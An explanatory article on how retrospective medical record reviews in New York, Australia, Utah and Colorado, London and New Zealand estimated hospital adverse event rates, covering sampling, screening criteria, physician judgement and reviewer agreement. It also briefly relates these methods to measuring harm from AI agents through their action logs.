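# Counting Harm by Reviewing Records, in Hospitals and in AI Agent Logs

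## How hospital injuries came to be counted from patient records

Researchers use retrospective chart review to estimate how often medical care injures patients. They draw a random sample of hospital records from a past year. Nurses screen the records for warning signs, and physicians read the flagged records and judge whether care caused an injury. Teams in the United States, Australia, Britain and New Zealand applied nearly the same procedure to records dated between 1984 and 1998. Their estimates ranged from 2.9% to 16.6% of hospital admissions.

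### Why hospitals had no count of their own

American hospitals in the early 1980s did not know how many patients they injured. Reporting was mostly voluntary, and doctors had little reason to report injuries they might be blamed or sued for. Surgical departments discussed deaths and complications at weekly meetings, but nobody kept a running count. States required hospitals to report deaths but rarely investigated the causes.

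Malpractice claims are a poor measure of how many patients are injured by negligent care. *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* compared injuries in 1992 hospital records with malpractice claims and found more injuries from negligence than claims. It also found that physicians who were sued had most likely given acceptable care. Elderly and poor patients were especially likely to suffer negligence and never sue.

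Better reporting would not have settled the matter either, because hospital patients can get worse from their illness alone. Davis, Lay-Yee and colleagues (2002), in *Adverse events in New Zealand public hospitals I*, describe an 80-year-old man, a composite of real patients, who came in with a heart attack. Doctors promptly gave him drugs to dissolve the clot and thin his blood. On the third day he had new chest pain, and he died 12 hours later. His death does not count as an injury from care, because it was caused by his disease.

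*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) describes a patient who had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination in which a doctor threads a tube into the arteries and injects dye. The test probably caused the stroke, even though there was good reason for it, the doctor did it properly, and the patient was not at high risk of a stroke. Like the previous patient, this one had heart trouble and suddenly got worse, but the cause was different. Only someone with clinical training who reads the whole record can judge the cause.

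### Adverse event, error, negligence, preventability

The stroke patient's case appears in the appendix to the first report of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, the review of New York records that later reviews used as a model. The study's central term is "adverse event". Brennan and colleagues use it for an injury that meets two conditions: medical care, not the patient's illness, caused it, and it either kept the patient in hospital longer or left them disabled when they went home (or did both). The stroke meets this definition even though nobody did anything wrong.

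Later teams kept this definition almost word for word but had to explain it to their reviewers. *Adverse events in British hospitals* (Vincent, Neale and Woloshynowych, 2001), a pilot study in London, gives the fullest explanation. According to its data supplement, the injury must be unintended, because surgeons sometimes injure patients on purpose for good reason, as in an amputation. Failing to diagnose or treat counts as much as treating wrongly. Recognised complications also count, a rule that had to be stated because clinicians tend to regard them as part of the treatment and are reluctant to call them adverse events.

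The term "adverse event" excludes harm too slight to lengthen the hospital stay or leave a disability. It also excludes bad care that hurts no one, such as giving a patient the wrong drug without ill effect. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures measure the consequences of negligence rather than its amount, because hospital records are probably a poor source of information on negligence that causes no injury.

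The New York study defined negligence as care below the standard expected of physicians in their community. In one case from its appendix, physicians performing an abortion after 13 weeks of pregnancy perforated the wall of the woman's uterus with a suction device and tore her colon without noticing. She reported severe pain, but they discharged her without examining her. An hour later she was in an emergency room, bleeding internally, and she needed surgery in two stages over the next four months. The reviewers judged this an adverse event due to negligence. Brennan and colleagues also explain that a bad reaction to a suitable drug is an unavoidable adverse event if the patient is taking it for the first time, but is due to negligence if the patient's sensitivity was already known.

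Every negligent injury involves an error, but many errors are not negligent. The study's second report, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991), defines an error as a mistake in performance or thought and uses appendicitis to illustrate the difference. A physician who misses the diagnosis in a patient with the classic history, typical signs and supporting laboratory results has made an error and been negligent. A surgeon who follows accepted practice, diagnoses appendicitis, operates and finds a healthy appendix has made an error in diagnosis but has not been negligent. The New York reviewers found at least one error behind 58% of adverse events and negligence behind 28%.

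Preventability became prominent with the Australian study, whose designers wanted a measure that would help hospitals improve without blaming doctors. *An analysis of the causes of adverse events* (Wilson, Harrison and colleagues, 1999) describes how reviewers looked for an error in management due to a failure to follow accepted practice "at an individual or system level". The system level covers cases where a hospital's procedures fail a patient even though no single physician falls below standard.

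The Harvard appendix includes a case that fits this definition, although its reviewers classified it as negligence. A middle-aged man had rectal bleeding. His physician examined only part of the lower bowel, found nothing, and reassured him while the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, having lost 14 kilograms, he entered hospital with colon cancer that had spread to the liver. The reviewers thought that proper investigation might have caught it while it was still curable. Wilson and colleagues report a similar case, in which doctors did not investigate a 62-year-old woman's signs of colon cancer until her bowel ruptured three months later. Her case scored 5.5 on the Australian scale, where 6 means virtually certain evidence that the injury was preventable. In another case, a doctor perforated a man's bowel during a routine examination. This injury was equally an adverse event, but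 it scored 3, below the cut-off of 4 for high preventability.

Wilson and colleagues call an injury preventable if current knowledge makes it possible to identify the error and so lower the chance of injury, even if no one could avoid it every time. Some injuries are not preventable even by this definition. Leape and colleagues mention bone marrow damage from chemotherapy, which doctors foresee and patients accept for the sake of the treatment.

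### From an insurance question to a random sample

Researchers began counting injuries from patient records to answer a question about insurance. In the 1970s the California Medical Association wanted to know how many patients suffered injuries for which a jury might award damages, so its researchers reviewed 20,864 records of patients discharged in 1974. They found such injuries, which they called "potentially compensable events", in 4.6% of the records, and put injuries from negligence at 0.8%. The records were a convenience sample, so the percentages describe the hospitals in the study and may not hold for California as a whole.

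The Harvard study grew out of the next insurance crisis. Malpractice premiums in the United States rose sharply in 1985. For obstetricians on Long Island, they went from $68,000 a year to $100,000. Reformers argued that the courts were an inefficient way to compensate injured patients and deter bad care, while others defended the courts. Neither side knew how many patients were injured by negligent care, or how many of those patients sued.

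Howard Hiatt of the Harvard School of Public Health and James Vorenberg, dean of Harvard Law School, proposed to find out. They also wanted to know whether a no-fault scheme, which would pay every patient injured by care regardless of blame, would be affordable. The president of the Massachusetts Medical Society thought the study was a very bad idea. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, whose state was spending heavily on liability claims, gave the study $3.2 million.

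The Harvard study's main advance over the California study was its sampling, which let the team estimate totals for all of New York. The team chose 51 of the state's hospitals at random, then chose patients at random from those discharged in 1984. Brennan and colleagues reviewed 30,121 records and estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7% of admissions and negligent ones in 1.0%. That came to an estimated 98,609 adverse events among New York's roughly 2.7 million discharges that year, including 27,179 due to negligence. More than half of the injured patients recovered within a month.

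The estimate of 13,451 deaths includes every death to which an adverse event contributed, however near death the patient already was. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, with lung cancer that had spread, whose lung collapsed when doctors inserted a catheter. The death counted in full, although the patient might otherwise have lived only hours or days longer.

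Brennan and colleagues say they took the concepts of adverse event and negligence from tort law, the branch of law under which patients sue. They therefore looked for injuries serious enough to matter in court, then assessed whether a physician's care had fallen below standard.

### Five studies and their rates

Other teams soon used the same procedure. Thomas, Studdert and colleagues (2000), in *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care*, applied it in Utah and Colorado because critics had questioned whether the New York results held elsewhere. They found an adverse event rate of 2.9% in each state, close to New York's. Australia's federal health department commissioned the Quality in Australian Health Care Study, which applied a modified version of the Harvard method to 1992 records and found a rate of 16.6%. Three members of the research team recall in *After the Quality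 in Australian Health Care Study, what happened?* (Hamilton, Gibberd and Harrison, 2014) that the government at first queried the number. The studies from London and New Zealand found rates between the American and Australian ones.

| Place | Year of records | Records | Share with an adverse event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1984 | 30,121 | 3.7% | Brennan and colleagues |
| Australia (two states) | 1992 | 14,179 | 16.6% | Wilson and colleagues |
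| Utah and Colorado | 1992 | more than 14,500, of 15,000 drawn | 2.9% | Thomas and colleagues |
| London (two hospitals) | 1998 | 1,014 | 10.8% | Vincent and colleagues |
| New Zealand | 1998 | 6,579 | 12.9% | Davis and colleagues |

The rates in the table are not directly comparable. Vincent and colleagues ran a pilot in two hospitals and four specialties, and they warn that other specialties might have lower rates. The New Zealand figure includes events that were discovered outside the sampled admission. When Davis and colleagues counted only those recorded during that admission, the rate fell to 11.2%. Hamilton and colleagues say that later national studies usually found a rate of about 10%, so the American figures look low and the Australian one looks high.

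Davis and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the gap between the New York and Australian rates mainly to a difference in purpose, since the Americans were studying legal liability and the Australians the quality of care. Small differences in method also contributed. Chance does not explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals, 3.2% to 4.2% in New York and 15.2% to 17.9% in Australia, are far apart. It is also hard to believe that Australian hospitals were four or five times as dangerous as American ones.

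Nearly identical procedures produced very different numbers. The reason matters beyond medicine because expert reviewers might be able to count the harm done by AI agents in the same way. If a rate can change several-fold with the purpose of the people measuring it, a rate of harm from AI agents would mean little until the people who measured it had explained how they made the equivalent choices.

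An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent's action log is the stored record of its instructions, its messages, its tool calls (requests to other software) and their results, and its written reasoning if the operator keeps it. A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent for a user, and corresponds to a hospital admission.

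Reviewers of agent logs face a problem similar to that of the two heart patients. If a user finds a database corrupted after an agent has worked on it, a reviewer would have to work out from the log whether the agent caused the damage or it was there before the session began.

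## How the records were sampled and screened

In New York, Australia and London, physicians read fewer than half of the sampled records. The final rate would not include an injury if researchers did not choose that hospital or admission, the hospital could not find the record, or nurses screened it out.

### Choosing hospitals and admissions

Reviewers had to travel to the hospitals because the records stayed there. The Australian nurses and doctors spent two to four weeks at each hospital. The state and national studies all read several hundred records in each of a few dozen hospitals, which is far cheaper than reading a handful in every hospital. Researchers call each sampled hospital stay an index admission.

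| Place | Hospitals | How the team chose them | What the rate can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 51 | At random from the state's acute care hospitals | All 2.67 million discharges in 1984 |
| Australia | 28 | At random within six types of hospital, in two states | The two states, and the rest of the country by assumption |
| New Zealand | 13 | The six largest, plus seven drawn at random | The country's 20 public general hospitals with more than 100 beds |
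| London | 2 | Pilot sites | Four specialties in those two hospitals |

In New York, each hospital listed everyone it had discharged in 1984, and the Harvard team drew 31,429 discharges from the lists. Discharges had unequal chances of selection, so Brennan and colleagues weighted each record by the number of discharges it represented, about 89 on average. With these weights, the 1,133 adverse events behind the published rate gave an estimate of 98,609 for the state. Thomas and colleagues also sampled in two steps, first hospitals and then discharges.

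The Australian team sorted hospitals into types, such as teaching, rural and private, and took more hospitals from the types with more admissions. It drew 31, but one teaching hospital declined to take part and two kept their records on microfiche, which did not suit the review. For practical reasons, the team drew only from New South Wales and South Australia, which hold nearly half of Australia's people. It then applied the 16.6% rate to all 2.82 million admissions in the country and estimated that about 470,000 involved an adverse event. This assumes that the rate also held in the other states, an assumption that has some support. The sampled patients closely matched New South Wales hospital patients in age and sex, and correcting for the mix of illnesses in Australian public hospitals lowered the rate only to 15.8%.

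Among New Zealand's smaller hospitals, the chance of selection rose with size, but Davis and colleagues took the same number of admissions, 575, from every hospital they chose. These two rules offset each other, because a hospital with twice as many admissions was twice as likely to be chosen, but each of its admissions was then half as likely to be taken. Within each hospital, the team put the year's admissions in date order, started at a random point and took admissions at a fixed interval, which spread the sample over the whole year. At a hospital with 23,000 admissions, they would have taken every fortieth. The sample resembled the country's hospital patients in age, sex, ethnic group and death rate, but the average stay was 5.1 days, compared with 6.9 nationally.

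The London records were also drawn at random, but only from admissions to two hospitals in two months of 1998. Vincent and colleagues found adverse events in 14.1% of general surgery patients and 4.0% of obstetric patients, so a different mix of wards would have given a different overall rate. They warned that they could not extrapolate with any precision, yet they also estimated that around 5% of the 8.5 million patients admitted each year in England and Wales suffer a preventable adverse event. Data from two hospitals can support only a rough guess at that national figure. They recommended that a proper national study review 500 records from each of at least 20 hospitals.

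The number of hospitals matters because injury rates differ between them. Five hundred records from one hospital tell us much less about other hospitals than about that one. If the 14,179 Australian records had been independent draws from the whole population, the 95% confidence interval around 16.6% would have run from about 16.0% to 17.2%. When the team allowed for differences between hospitals, the interval was 15.2% to 17.9%, more than twice as wide. With only two hospitals, as in London, it is almost impossible to estimate the uncertainty that comes from these differences.

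Every study except the London one, which covered only its four specialties, excluded psychiatric patients. The Australian and New Zealand studies also excluded patients who went home the same day. The New Zealand team reasoned that a day patient who was seriously injured would need to be admitted to a hospital bed, and that this second admission could then be sampled.

### Records that hospitals could not find

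Some of the chosen records were missing or unusable. Brennan and colleagues obtained 30,195 of their 31,429 records (96.1%) at the first attempt. In New Zealand, 744 of 7,475 were unusable because the record was missing, the patient was back in hospital, or the admission should not have been in the sample. The Australian team failed to screen 445 records. It presumed that 38% of these were misfiled. Another 4% were in court, generally for claims unrelated to medical care.

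Missing records would bias the rate if injured patients' records went missing more often than others, which is quite possible because a lawyer or a complaints office may have borrowed them. To check, the Harvard team made follow-up visits to six hospitals and found 154 of 326 missing records. Reviewers found adverse events in 2.5% of the recovered records, compared with 3.7% in the study as a whole.

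This result is weak evidence, although Brennan and colleagues found it reassuring. A rate of 2.5% in 154 records is only about four adverse events, and the other 172 records were never found. By contrast, in the team's work on malpractice claims, the rate was more than four times as high among records located on later visits (4 claims in 580 records) as among those located at first (47 in 30,195), though four claims are equally weak evidence. Missing records could have had little effect on the New York estimate because there were so few of them. Even if the event rate among the missing 3.9% had been double the rate in the rest, the overall figure would have risen only from 3.7% to about 3.8%.

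### The 18 warning signs

To save the physicians' time, the nurses passed on only the records that showed at least one of 18 warning signs. The Australian physicians were all specialists with at least ten years' experience, and at least two of them read each flagged record. They completed more than 14,000 reviews, and would have needed more than 28,000 without the screening.

The nine Australian nurses each had at least five years of clinical experience and took a two-week course in the study's rules. Each screened between 636 and 2,683 records. In New York, medical-records analysts did some of this work alongside nurses. *Design of a retrospective patient record study*, the plan for a later Dutch survey that used the same kind of list, describes a shortcut in which nurses read the nursing notes first and turned to the doctors' notes only if they had found no warning sign. They marked what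 they found with sticky notes.

Many of the criteria are events on a ward when treatment has gone badly, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre or a cardiac arrest. Others concern a related stay before or after the index admission. Two others are a patient's recorded dissatisfaction with care and any letter that suggests a lawsuit. The last criterion covers any other undesirable outcome. Meeting a criterion does not prove that care caused an injury.

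The Australian team reported how often each criterion appeared and how strongly it was associated with an adverse event. These are some of the results:

| Warning sign | Share of records | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned admission before the index admission | 23.5% | 7.2 |
| Unplanned readmission after discharge | 14.1% | 4.8 |
| Any other undesirable outcome | 6.5% | 3.8 |
| Infection acquired in hospital | 5.5% | 7.6 |
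| Injury related to abortion or delivery | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 3.1% | 2.4 |
| Unplanned return to the operating theatre | 1.3% | 14.5 |
| Documents that indicate litigation | 0.1% | 3.9 |

An odds ratio compares records that meet a criterion with records that do not. The odds in each group are the number of records with an adverse event divided by the number without one. About 184 Australian records showed an unplanned return to the operating theatre. The published figures imply that about 135 of these had an adverse event and 49 did not, which gives odds of 2.75. The odds in all the other records were about 0.19, so the odds ratio is 2.75 divided by 0.19, or 14.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that adverse events were equally common in both groups. The criterion of injury related to abortion or delivery is close to this, with a ratio of 1.3.

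A criterion with a high odds ratio may still find only a small share of the adverse events. Return to theatre is a strong signal but rare, and those 135 records are only about 6% of the 2,353 in which the Australian physicians confirmed an adverse event. The same calculation for an unplanned earlier admission gives roughly 1,380 records, well over half of the total. This criterion found so many partly because nearly half of the adverse events the Australian team chose to count had happened before the index admission and were the reason for it.

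The same criterion can be nearly useless in a hospital with other aims. *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a Dutch university hospital in Maastricht that screens the record of every patient who dies there. The hospital's version of the criterion covered any related admission in the previous 12 months. It kept flagging patients who had come in for planned chemotherapy, so the hospital cut the period to three months.

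The odds ratios may also overstate how well the criteria identify injuries. Each physician received the nurse's form, with the criteria marked, before reading the record. A marked criterion may have drawn the physician's attention to an injury they would otherwise have missed.

Nurses flagged 43.7% of records in Australia, about 40% in London (405 of 1,014) and only about 26% in New York (7,817 of 30,195). The lists of criteria were similar, so part of this gap must come from how screeners applied them or from what the records contained. Screening leaves room for judgement. When two Australian nurses independently screened the same 2,574 records, they agreed on whether any criterion was present in 84% of them (a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed well on unplanned readmissions and returns to the operating theatre, but much less on whether a discharge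 home had been inappropriate or an outcome "undesirable".

The Maastricht study shows that even one team can apply a vague criterion very inconsistently. Klein and colleagues had the hospital's nurses screen 100 records a second time, with new identification numbers so that the nurses could not look up the earlier result. They marked "other patient complication" in 5 records the first time and 27 the second.

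### Estimating what the screen missed

To find out how many adverse events the nurses overlooked, someone has to read records that they cleared. A screen of agent logs would need the same check. At the first two hospitals in the Australian study, a physician fully reviewed 413 records that met none of the criteria and found an adverse event in three of them.

The team assumed that the same proportion held for all 7,979 cleared records in the study:

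7,979 × 3 / 413 = 58 missed records with an adverse event

Physicians had confirmed adverse events in 2,353 of the records the nurses flagged, so the estimated true total was 2,353 + 58 = 2,411 records. Sensitivity, the share of true events that a test catches, was 2,353 / 2,411, or 97.6%. Specificity is the share of event-free records that the test correctly clears. The nurses cleared 7,979 − 58 = 7,921 of the 11,768 event-free records, or 67.3%. The screen therefore missed few records with adverse events, but it sent physicians thousands of records in which they found none.

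The figure of 97.6% depends on three records. If the physician had found six, the estimate would have been about 116 missed and a sensitivity of 95.3%. The team's 95% confidence interval runs from 94.4% to 99.1%, or from about 140 missed to about 21. The interval accounts only for random variation in which records were drawn. All 413 came from two of the 28 hospitals and were reviewed at the start of the project, when the nurses were new to the task. The calculation also relies on one physician's reading being correct, although two Australian physicians often disagreed about the same record.

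This uncertainty has only a small effect on the adverse event rate. Adding the 58 missed records raises the Australian rate from 16.6% to 17.0%, and adding 140 raises it to 17.6%. Screening errors of this size could not account for the difference between the Australian and American rates.

The New York study reported a sensitivity of 89%. A supervisor screened 1% of all the records again on a blank form, and the team treated the supervisor's result as correct. The 89% measures how well the screeners found the warning signs that their supervisor found, not how well those signs detect injuries. If a patient suffered an injury that met none of the 18 criteria, the screener and supervisor would both clear the record, and the test would count this as a success. This test is weaker than the Australian one, so the two percentages do not show that the Australian nurses missed fewer injuries.

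Klein and colleagues tested the criteria against expert reading, as the Australians had, but included a much larger share of records that had met no criterion. A committee of specialists read 100 records, half of which had met a criterion at the first screening. After adjusting the results to represent all 2,182 deaths in the period, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 92% and specificity at 58%.

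Their counts suggest that a single screening does worse than 92%. The committee found adverse events in 28 of the 50 records that the nurses had flagged the first time and in 7 of the 50 they had cleared. In five of those seven, the nurses noticed a warning sign on the second pass, so the criteria had covered these cases and the nurses had overlooked them. The other two had no warning sign at either screening. A hospital normally screens each record once, so it would have missed all seven. The patients in this sample had died, and adverse events are common among such patients, so the miss rate does not apply to ordinary admissions. Still, in this small sample, tired or hurried reading seems to have been a bigger problem than gaps in the criteria. Klein and colleagues suggest relying more on the objective criteria, or having software search for them.

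### Incomplete records

Reviewers can find only what somebody wrote down. The Australian nurses noted which parts of each record were present. Nursing notes were present in 99% of cases, but doctors' progress notes in 74% and a discharge summary in 72%. Overall, 53% of the records lacked at least one part they should have had.

The less complete the record, the fewer adverse events the reviewers found:

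| Parts missing from the record | Admissions with an adverse event |
|---|---|
| None | 18.4% |
| One | 16.8% |
| Two | 14.4% |
| Three | 13.0% |
| Four | 11.5% |

The Australian team concluded that reviewers are less likely to detect an injury when documents are missing, and it ruled out differences between types of hospital as the cause. If missed injuries explain the whole pattern, complete records would have raised the rate from 16.6% to about 18.4%. But part of the pattern could arise because a patient who stays one night for a minor procedure has both fewer documents and less opportunity to be injured than a patient who is ill for weeks. The published comparison does not separate these explanations, so 18.4% is better treated as an upper estimate of the effect of correcting for missing documents.

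Gaps in the records seldom stopped reviewers from reaching a verdict. In 24 Australian cases, the physicians strongly suspected an adverse event but could not confirm it from the record. Davis and colleagues report that more than 85% of the New Zealand records had enough information to complete every part of the screening form. Injuries that the record doesn't mention are a greater difficulty, because neither the nurse nor the physician reviewing it would know that anything was missing.

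Uneven record-keeping also distorts comparisons between hospitals. In New York the notes were sparsest in small private hospitals, where only the patient's own doctor wrote progress notes. In teaching hospitals, junior doctors, medical students and nurses wrote them too. The Harvard team found higher adverse event rates in large academic hospitals than in community ones. Academic hospitals treat sicker patients and attempt riskier procedures, which may explain the difference. But they also keep fuller records, and reviewers cannot easily tell how much of the difference comes from more injuries and how much from more complete notes.

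## How physicians decided that care had caused an injury

The Australian nurses flagged about 6,200 records, and physicians found an adverse event in 38% of them. Two physicians separately read each flagged record. They asked whether the patient had suffered an unintended injury or complication, whether it had led to death, disability or a longer stay, and whether care rather than disease had caused it. An admission counted only if all three answers were yes.

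### Three tests for each record

One Australian record described a 50-year-old woman with unstable angina, a form of chest pain that can precede a heart attack. Doctors injected dye to X-ray her coronary arteries, and she had an allergic reaction so severe that her heart stopped. They revived her quickly and she suffered no lasting damage, but she spent ten more days in hospital. The reaction was an unintended injury, it lengthened her stay, and the dye caused it, so her case met all three criteria. Her record contained no sign of an earlier reaction to dye, and the reviewers judged that this one was not preventable.

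An elderly man's case passed the first two tests but failed the third. He had broken his hip in a fall, and surgeons repaired it early and without complication. Three days later he bled heavily from the upper gut and died. To blame care, a reviewer had to identify something the staff did or failed to do. The man had no history of such bleeding, the doctors had no reason to suspect it, and they seem to have recognised it promptly. The reviewers concluded that care had not caused his death. Another physician might have suspected that the strain of surgery or a painkiller had set off the bleeding, and the reviewers had only the record to judge from.

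In a third case, care clearly did harm, but the reviewers recorded it as an injury from care and not as an adverse event. A patient with severe nervous system damage was in hospital for assessment and rehabilitation. A bladder catheter led to repeated urinary infections, which needed treatment more than once. The infections left no disability, and the patient's underlying condition would have required just as long a stay without them.

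Causation is harder to judge when doctors may have done too little. A 67-year-old Australian woman collapsed and died ten days after surgery to remove her gallbladder. The autopsy found extensive clots in her veins and a large one blocking the arteries to her lungs. Her record did not show that she had received treatment to prevent clots, and the reviewers judged her death a highly preventable adverse event. They had to assume that she had not received the treatment, because nobody had recorded it, and imagine how she would have fared with it.

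According to the data supplement by Vincent and colleagues, the London reviewers' rule was to count a failure to halt a disease as an injury from care only if standard treatment would clearly have prevented the harm. This rule makes the causation test depend partly on what good care would have been, although the reviewers were supposed to judge preventability separately.

Omissions were common, and physicians found them hard to agree on. The Australian reviewers attributed 52% of adverse events to something staff had failed to do and 27% to something they had done, and could not classify the rest. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996), an analysis of 7,533 pairs of reviews by New York physicians, found the most agreement about wound infections and the least about injuries from a failure to diagnose or treat.

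### The causation scale

Reviewers seldom had proof that care had caused an injury, so they recorded how confident they were. The Australian form gave them six choices:

| Score | Evidence that care caused the injury |
|---|---|
| 1 | Virtually none |
| 2 | Slight to modest |
| 3 | Less likely than not, but a close call |
| 4 | More likely than not, but a close call |
| 5 | Moderate to strong |
| 6 | Virtually certain |

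The other studies used nearly the same scale. The New York and London studies counted only scores of 4 or more, while an Australian review ended with a finding of "no adverse event" only at a score of 1.

The scale has a weakness when care and disease both contribute to an injury, because a single number cannot record both how much care contributed and how confident the reviewer is that it did. Suppose two physicians agree that an old man's pneumonia was mainly due to his frailty and partly to heavy sedation. One might give a 6, certain that sedation played some part. The other might give a 2, because frailty was the main cause. The Australian reviewers had to consider how far care rather than disease was responsible, then express the answer as a degree of confidence.

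Researchers call this method structured implicit review, which Davis and colleagues define as the guided exercise of professional judgement. It is "implicit" because no written rule determines the verdict. A nurse can check whether a patient returned unexpectedly to the operating theatre, but no list could cover every combination of illness, treatment and outcome. It is "structured" because every physician answers the same questions in the same order. The New Zealand form had seven questions before the causation score. On the London form, which included the definition of an adverse event, clinicians had to judge causation before giving a final verdict.

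Vincent and colleagues thought that later studies could replace some of this judgement with standard criteria for the more important types of event. A criterion might define which wound infections count. Such criteria would be easiest to write for injuries that physicians already agree on, and would help least with missed diagnoses.

The physicians had much less training in the method than the nurses. The 21 Australian doctors took a two-day course and received a manual. Nine were specialists in internal medicine, five were anaesthetists, four were obstetricians, two were surgeons and one was a paediatrician. Another 22 specialists were available to advise them. Five of the 21 reviewed 62% of the records, so the national estimate depends heavily on how a few people made their judgments.

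### From injuries to adverse events

The Australian team published the number of records that passed each test, which makes it possible to see how much each one reduced the rate:

| Stage | Records | Share of the 14,179 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse found a warning sign | about 6,200 | 43.7% |
| Physicians found an injury or complication | 4,035 | 28.5% |
| It led to death, disability or a longer stay | 3,471 | 24.5% |
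| Care caused it | 2,353 | 16.6% |

The severity test removed 564 records, and the causation test removed 1,118, almost a third of those that reached it. The same patient outcomes could have produced a different rate. It would have been 24.5% if the physicians had blamed care for every serious injury or complication, and could have been well below 16.6% if they had been harder to convince.

The physicians also disagreed about matters other than causation. Two Australian readers agreed in 74% of records on whether there had been an injury or complication, and in 87% on whether there had been disability or a longer stay. They agreed on causation in 71% when the scores were grouped into three bands (1, 2–3 and 4–6). These percentages need to be corrected for chance agreement before they can be compared.

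### Agreement beyond chance

Two physicians who know nothing about a case will still agree some of the time. If each says "no adverse event" about nine records in ten, picked at random, they will agree on 82% of them: 81% where both say no, and 1% where both say yes. Kappa measures how far reviewers do better than this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Brennan and colleagues tested the New York judgements by having a second team review all the flagged records at two hospitals. The two reviews covered the same 318 records. They agreed that 249 records showed no adverse event and that 35 did. They disagreed on the other 34, with one review finding an adverse event in 21 of them and the other review finding one in the remaining 13.

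Observed agreement was therefore (249 + 35) / 318, or 0.893. To work out chance agreement, start with how often each review gave each answer. One found no event in 270 records and the other in 262, so by chance both would have said no in this share of records:

(270 / 318) × (262 / 318) = 0.6995

They found events in 48 and 56 records, so by chance both would have said yes in this share:

(48 / 318) × (56 / 318) = 0.0266

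Together these make a chance agreement of 0.726, or 73%. The formula then gives:

kappa = (0.893 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726) = 0.61

The reviews did about three-fifths as well as they could have done beyond chance.

The same 318 records give a very different result for negligence:

| | Adverse event | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviews said no | 249 | 293 |
| Both said yes | 35 | 4 |
| Only one said yes | 21 + 13 | 12 + 9 |
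| Observed agreement | 89% | 93% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 73% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.24 |

Agreement between the two reviews was higher for negligence than for adverse events, yet kappa was less than half as high because negligence was rare. In both reviews, the reviewers found no negligence in almost every record, so they would have agreed on 91% of records even if they had assigned their few findings of negligence at random. Actual agreement was two percentage points higher, out of a possible nine.

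At least one review found an adverse event in 69 records, and both reviews found one in 35 of these, about half. At least one review found negligence in 25 records, and both did in only 4. A high percentage of agreement can therefore come almost entirely from records in which neither review found anything. If serious harm is rare in AI agents' sessions, reviewers of action logs would reach high agreement for the same reason.

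Brennan and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry too much about the negligence result. First, kappa rose to 0.49 when they counted any evidence of negligence instead of requiring a verdict of "more likely than not". Physicians often noticed the same questionable care but disagreed about how far it fell short. Second, the test involved only two teams, and an earlier pilot with more physicians had found better agreement on negligence.

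They also argued that the overall rates were sound even if individual verdicts were not, because the two reviews found similar numbers of adverse events, 48 and 56. If each team misses about the same number of events that the other finds, the totals will be similar. But this argument covers only random errors. The same instructors had taught both teams the same definitions, and if that training made all the physicians too strict or too lenient, both totals would be wrong by a similar amount.

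The Australian and New Zealand studies reported somewhat lower agreement on adverse events. Two Australian physicians reading the same record agreed 80% of the time, a kappa of 0.55. In New Zealand, where an expert reread one record in ten, kappa was 0.47. These figures are not a fair basis for ranking the studies by quality, because the New York figure is for agreement between two review teams, the Australian one between two individuals, and the New Zealand one between a reviewer and an expert. The two Australian readers had also seen the same nurse's form, which may have steered them towards the same event.

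Physicians' answers to the separate Australian questions had kappas of 0.43 for whether there was an injury, 0.49 for whether it led to disability or a longer stay, and 0.42 for causation. Surprisingly, physicians found it about as hard to agree that something had gone wrong as to agree on its cause. This may be partly because a sick patient's record contains many setbacks, and two readers can focus on different ones. In 51 records, usually complex ones, later discussion led to the conclusion that neither physician had picked the most damaging event.

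Reviewers agreed even less on preventability. Kappa was 0.33 in Australia, and *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reported only 0.03 for 19 records that different doctors reread. The Australian reviewers rated 70% of fatal events highly preventable but only 47% of those that healed within a month, and the study team suspected that knowing the outcome explained some of the difference.

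### What happened when reviewers disagreed

Each team needed a rule for turning conflicting verdicts into a single count, and the rules differed:

| Place | First reading | How the team settled doubts or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Two physicians, separately | A supervising physician read the record independently; the average score had to be at least 4 |
| Australia | Two physicians, separately | The two reviewed the record again and presented their forms to a third, and the three reached a consensus |
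| New Zealand | One physician | An expert ruled when the physician disagreed with the nurse |
| London | One physician | Assessors reread and discussed difficult records |

Averaging the physicians' scores can give a different result from counting their votes. If one physician scores 5 and another 3, the average is 4 and the event counts, although only one of them thought it more likely than not that care had caused the injury. If one is virtually certain and scores 6 while the other sees no evidence and scores 1, the average is 3.5 and the event does not count.

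In London, most flagged records had a single reader. Vincent and colleagues arranged a second reading only for difficult issues. This saves time, but it relies on the first reader to notice that a case is difficult. If that physician misses an injury and is confident in the judgment, the record will not get a second reading.

The Australian figures show how much the rule for handling disagreements can matter. In 1,993 records, the two physicians disagreed about something important enough to need a third physician. In 618 of these, both had found an adverse event and differed only on details such as its causation score. In the other 1,375, only one had found an adverse event. After discussion, 906 of these were classified as adverse events and 469 were not.

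Subtracting the 906 from the final total of 2,353 leaves 1,447 records in which both physicians had found an adverse event from the start. This allows an approximate calculation of the rate under other rules:

| Rule | Records counted | Adverse event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both first readers must find an event | 1,447 | about 10% |
| Disputed records go to a third physician (the rule used) | 2,353 | 16.6% |
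| Either first reader is enough | 2,822 | about 20% |

The loosest of these rules gives about twice the adverse event rate of the strictest, with the same patients, records and physicians. The disputed records that were counted as adverse events amount to 6.4% of all admissions, more than New York's entire rate of 3.7%.

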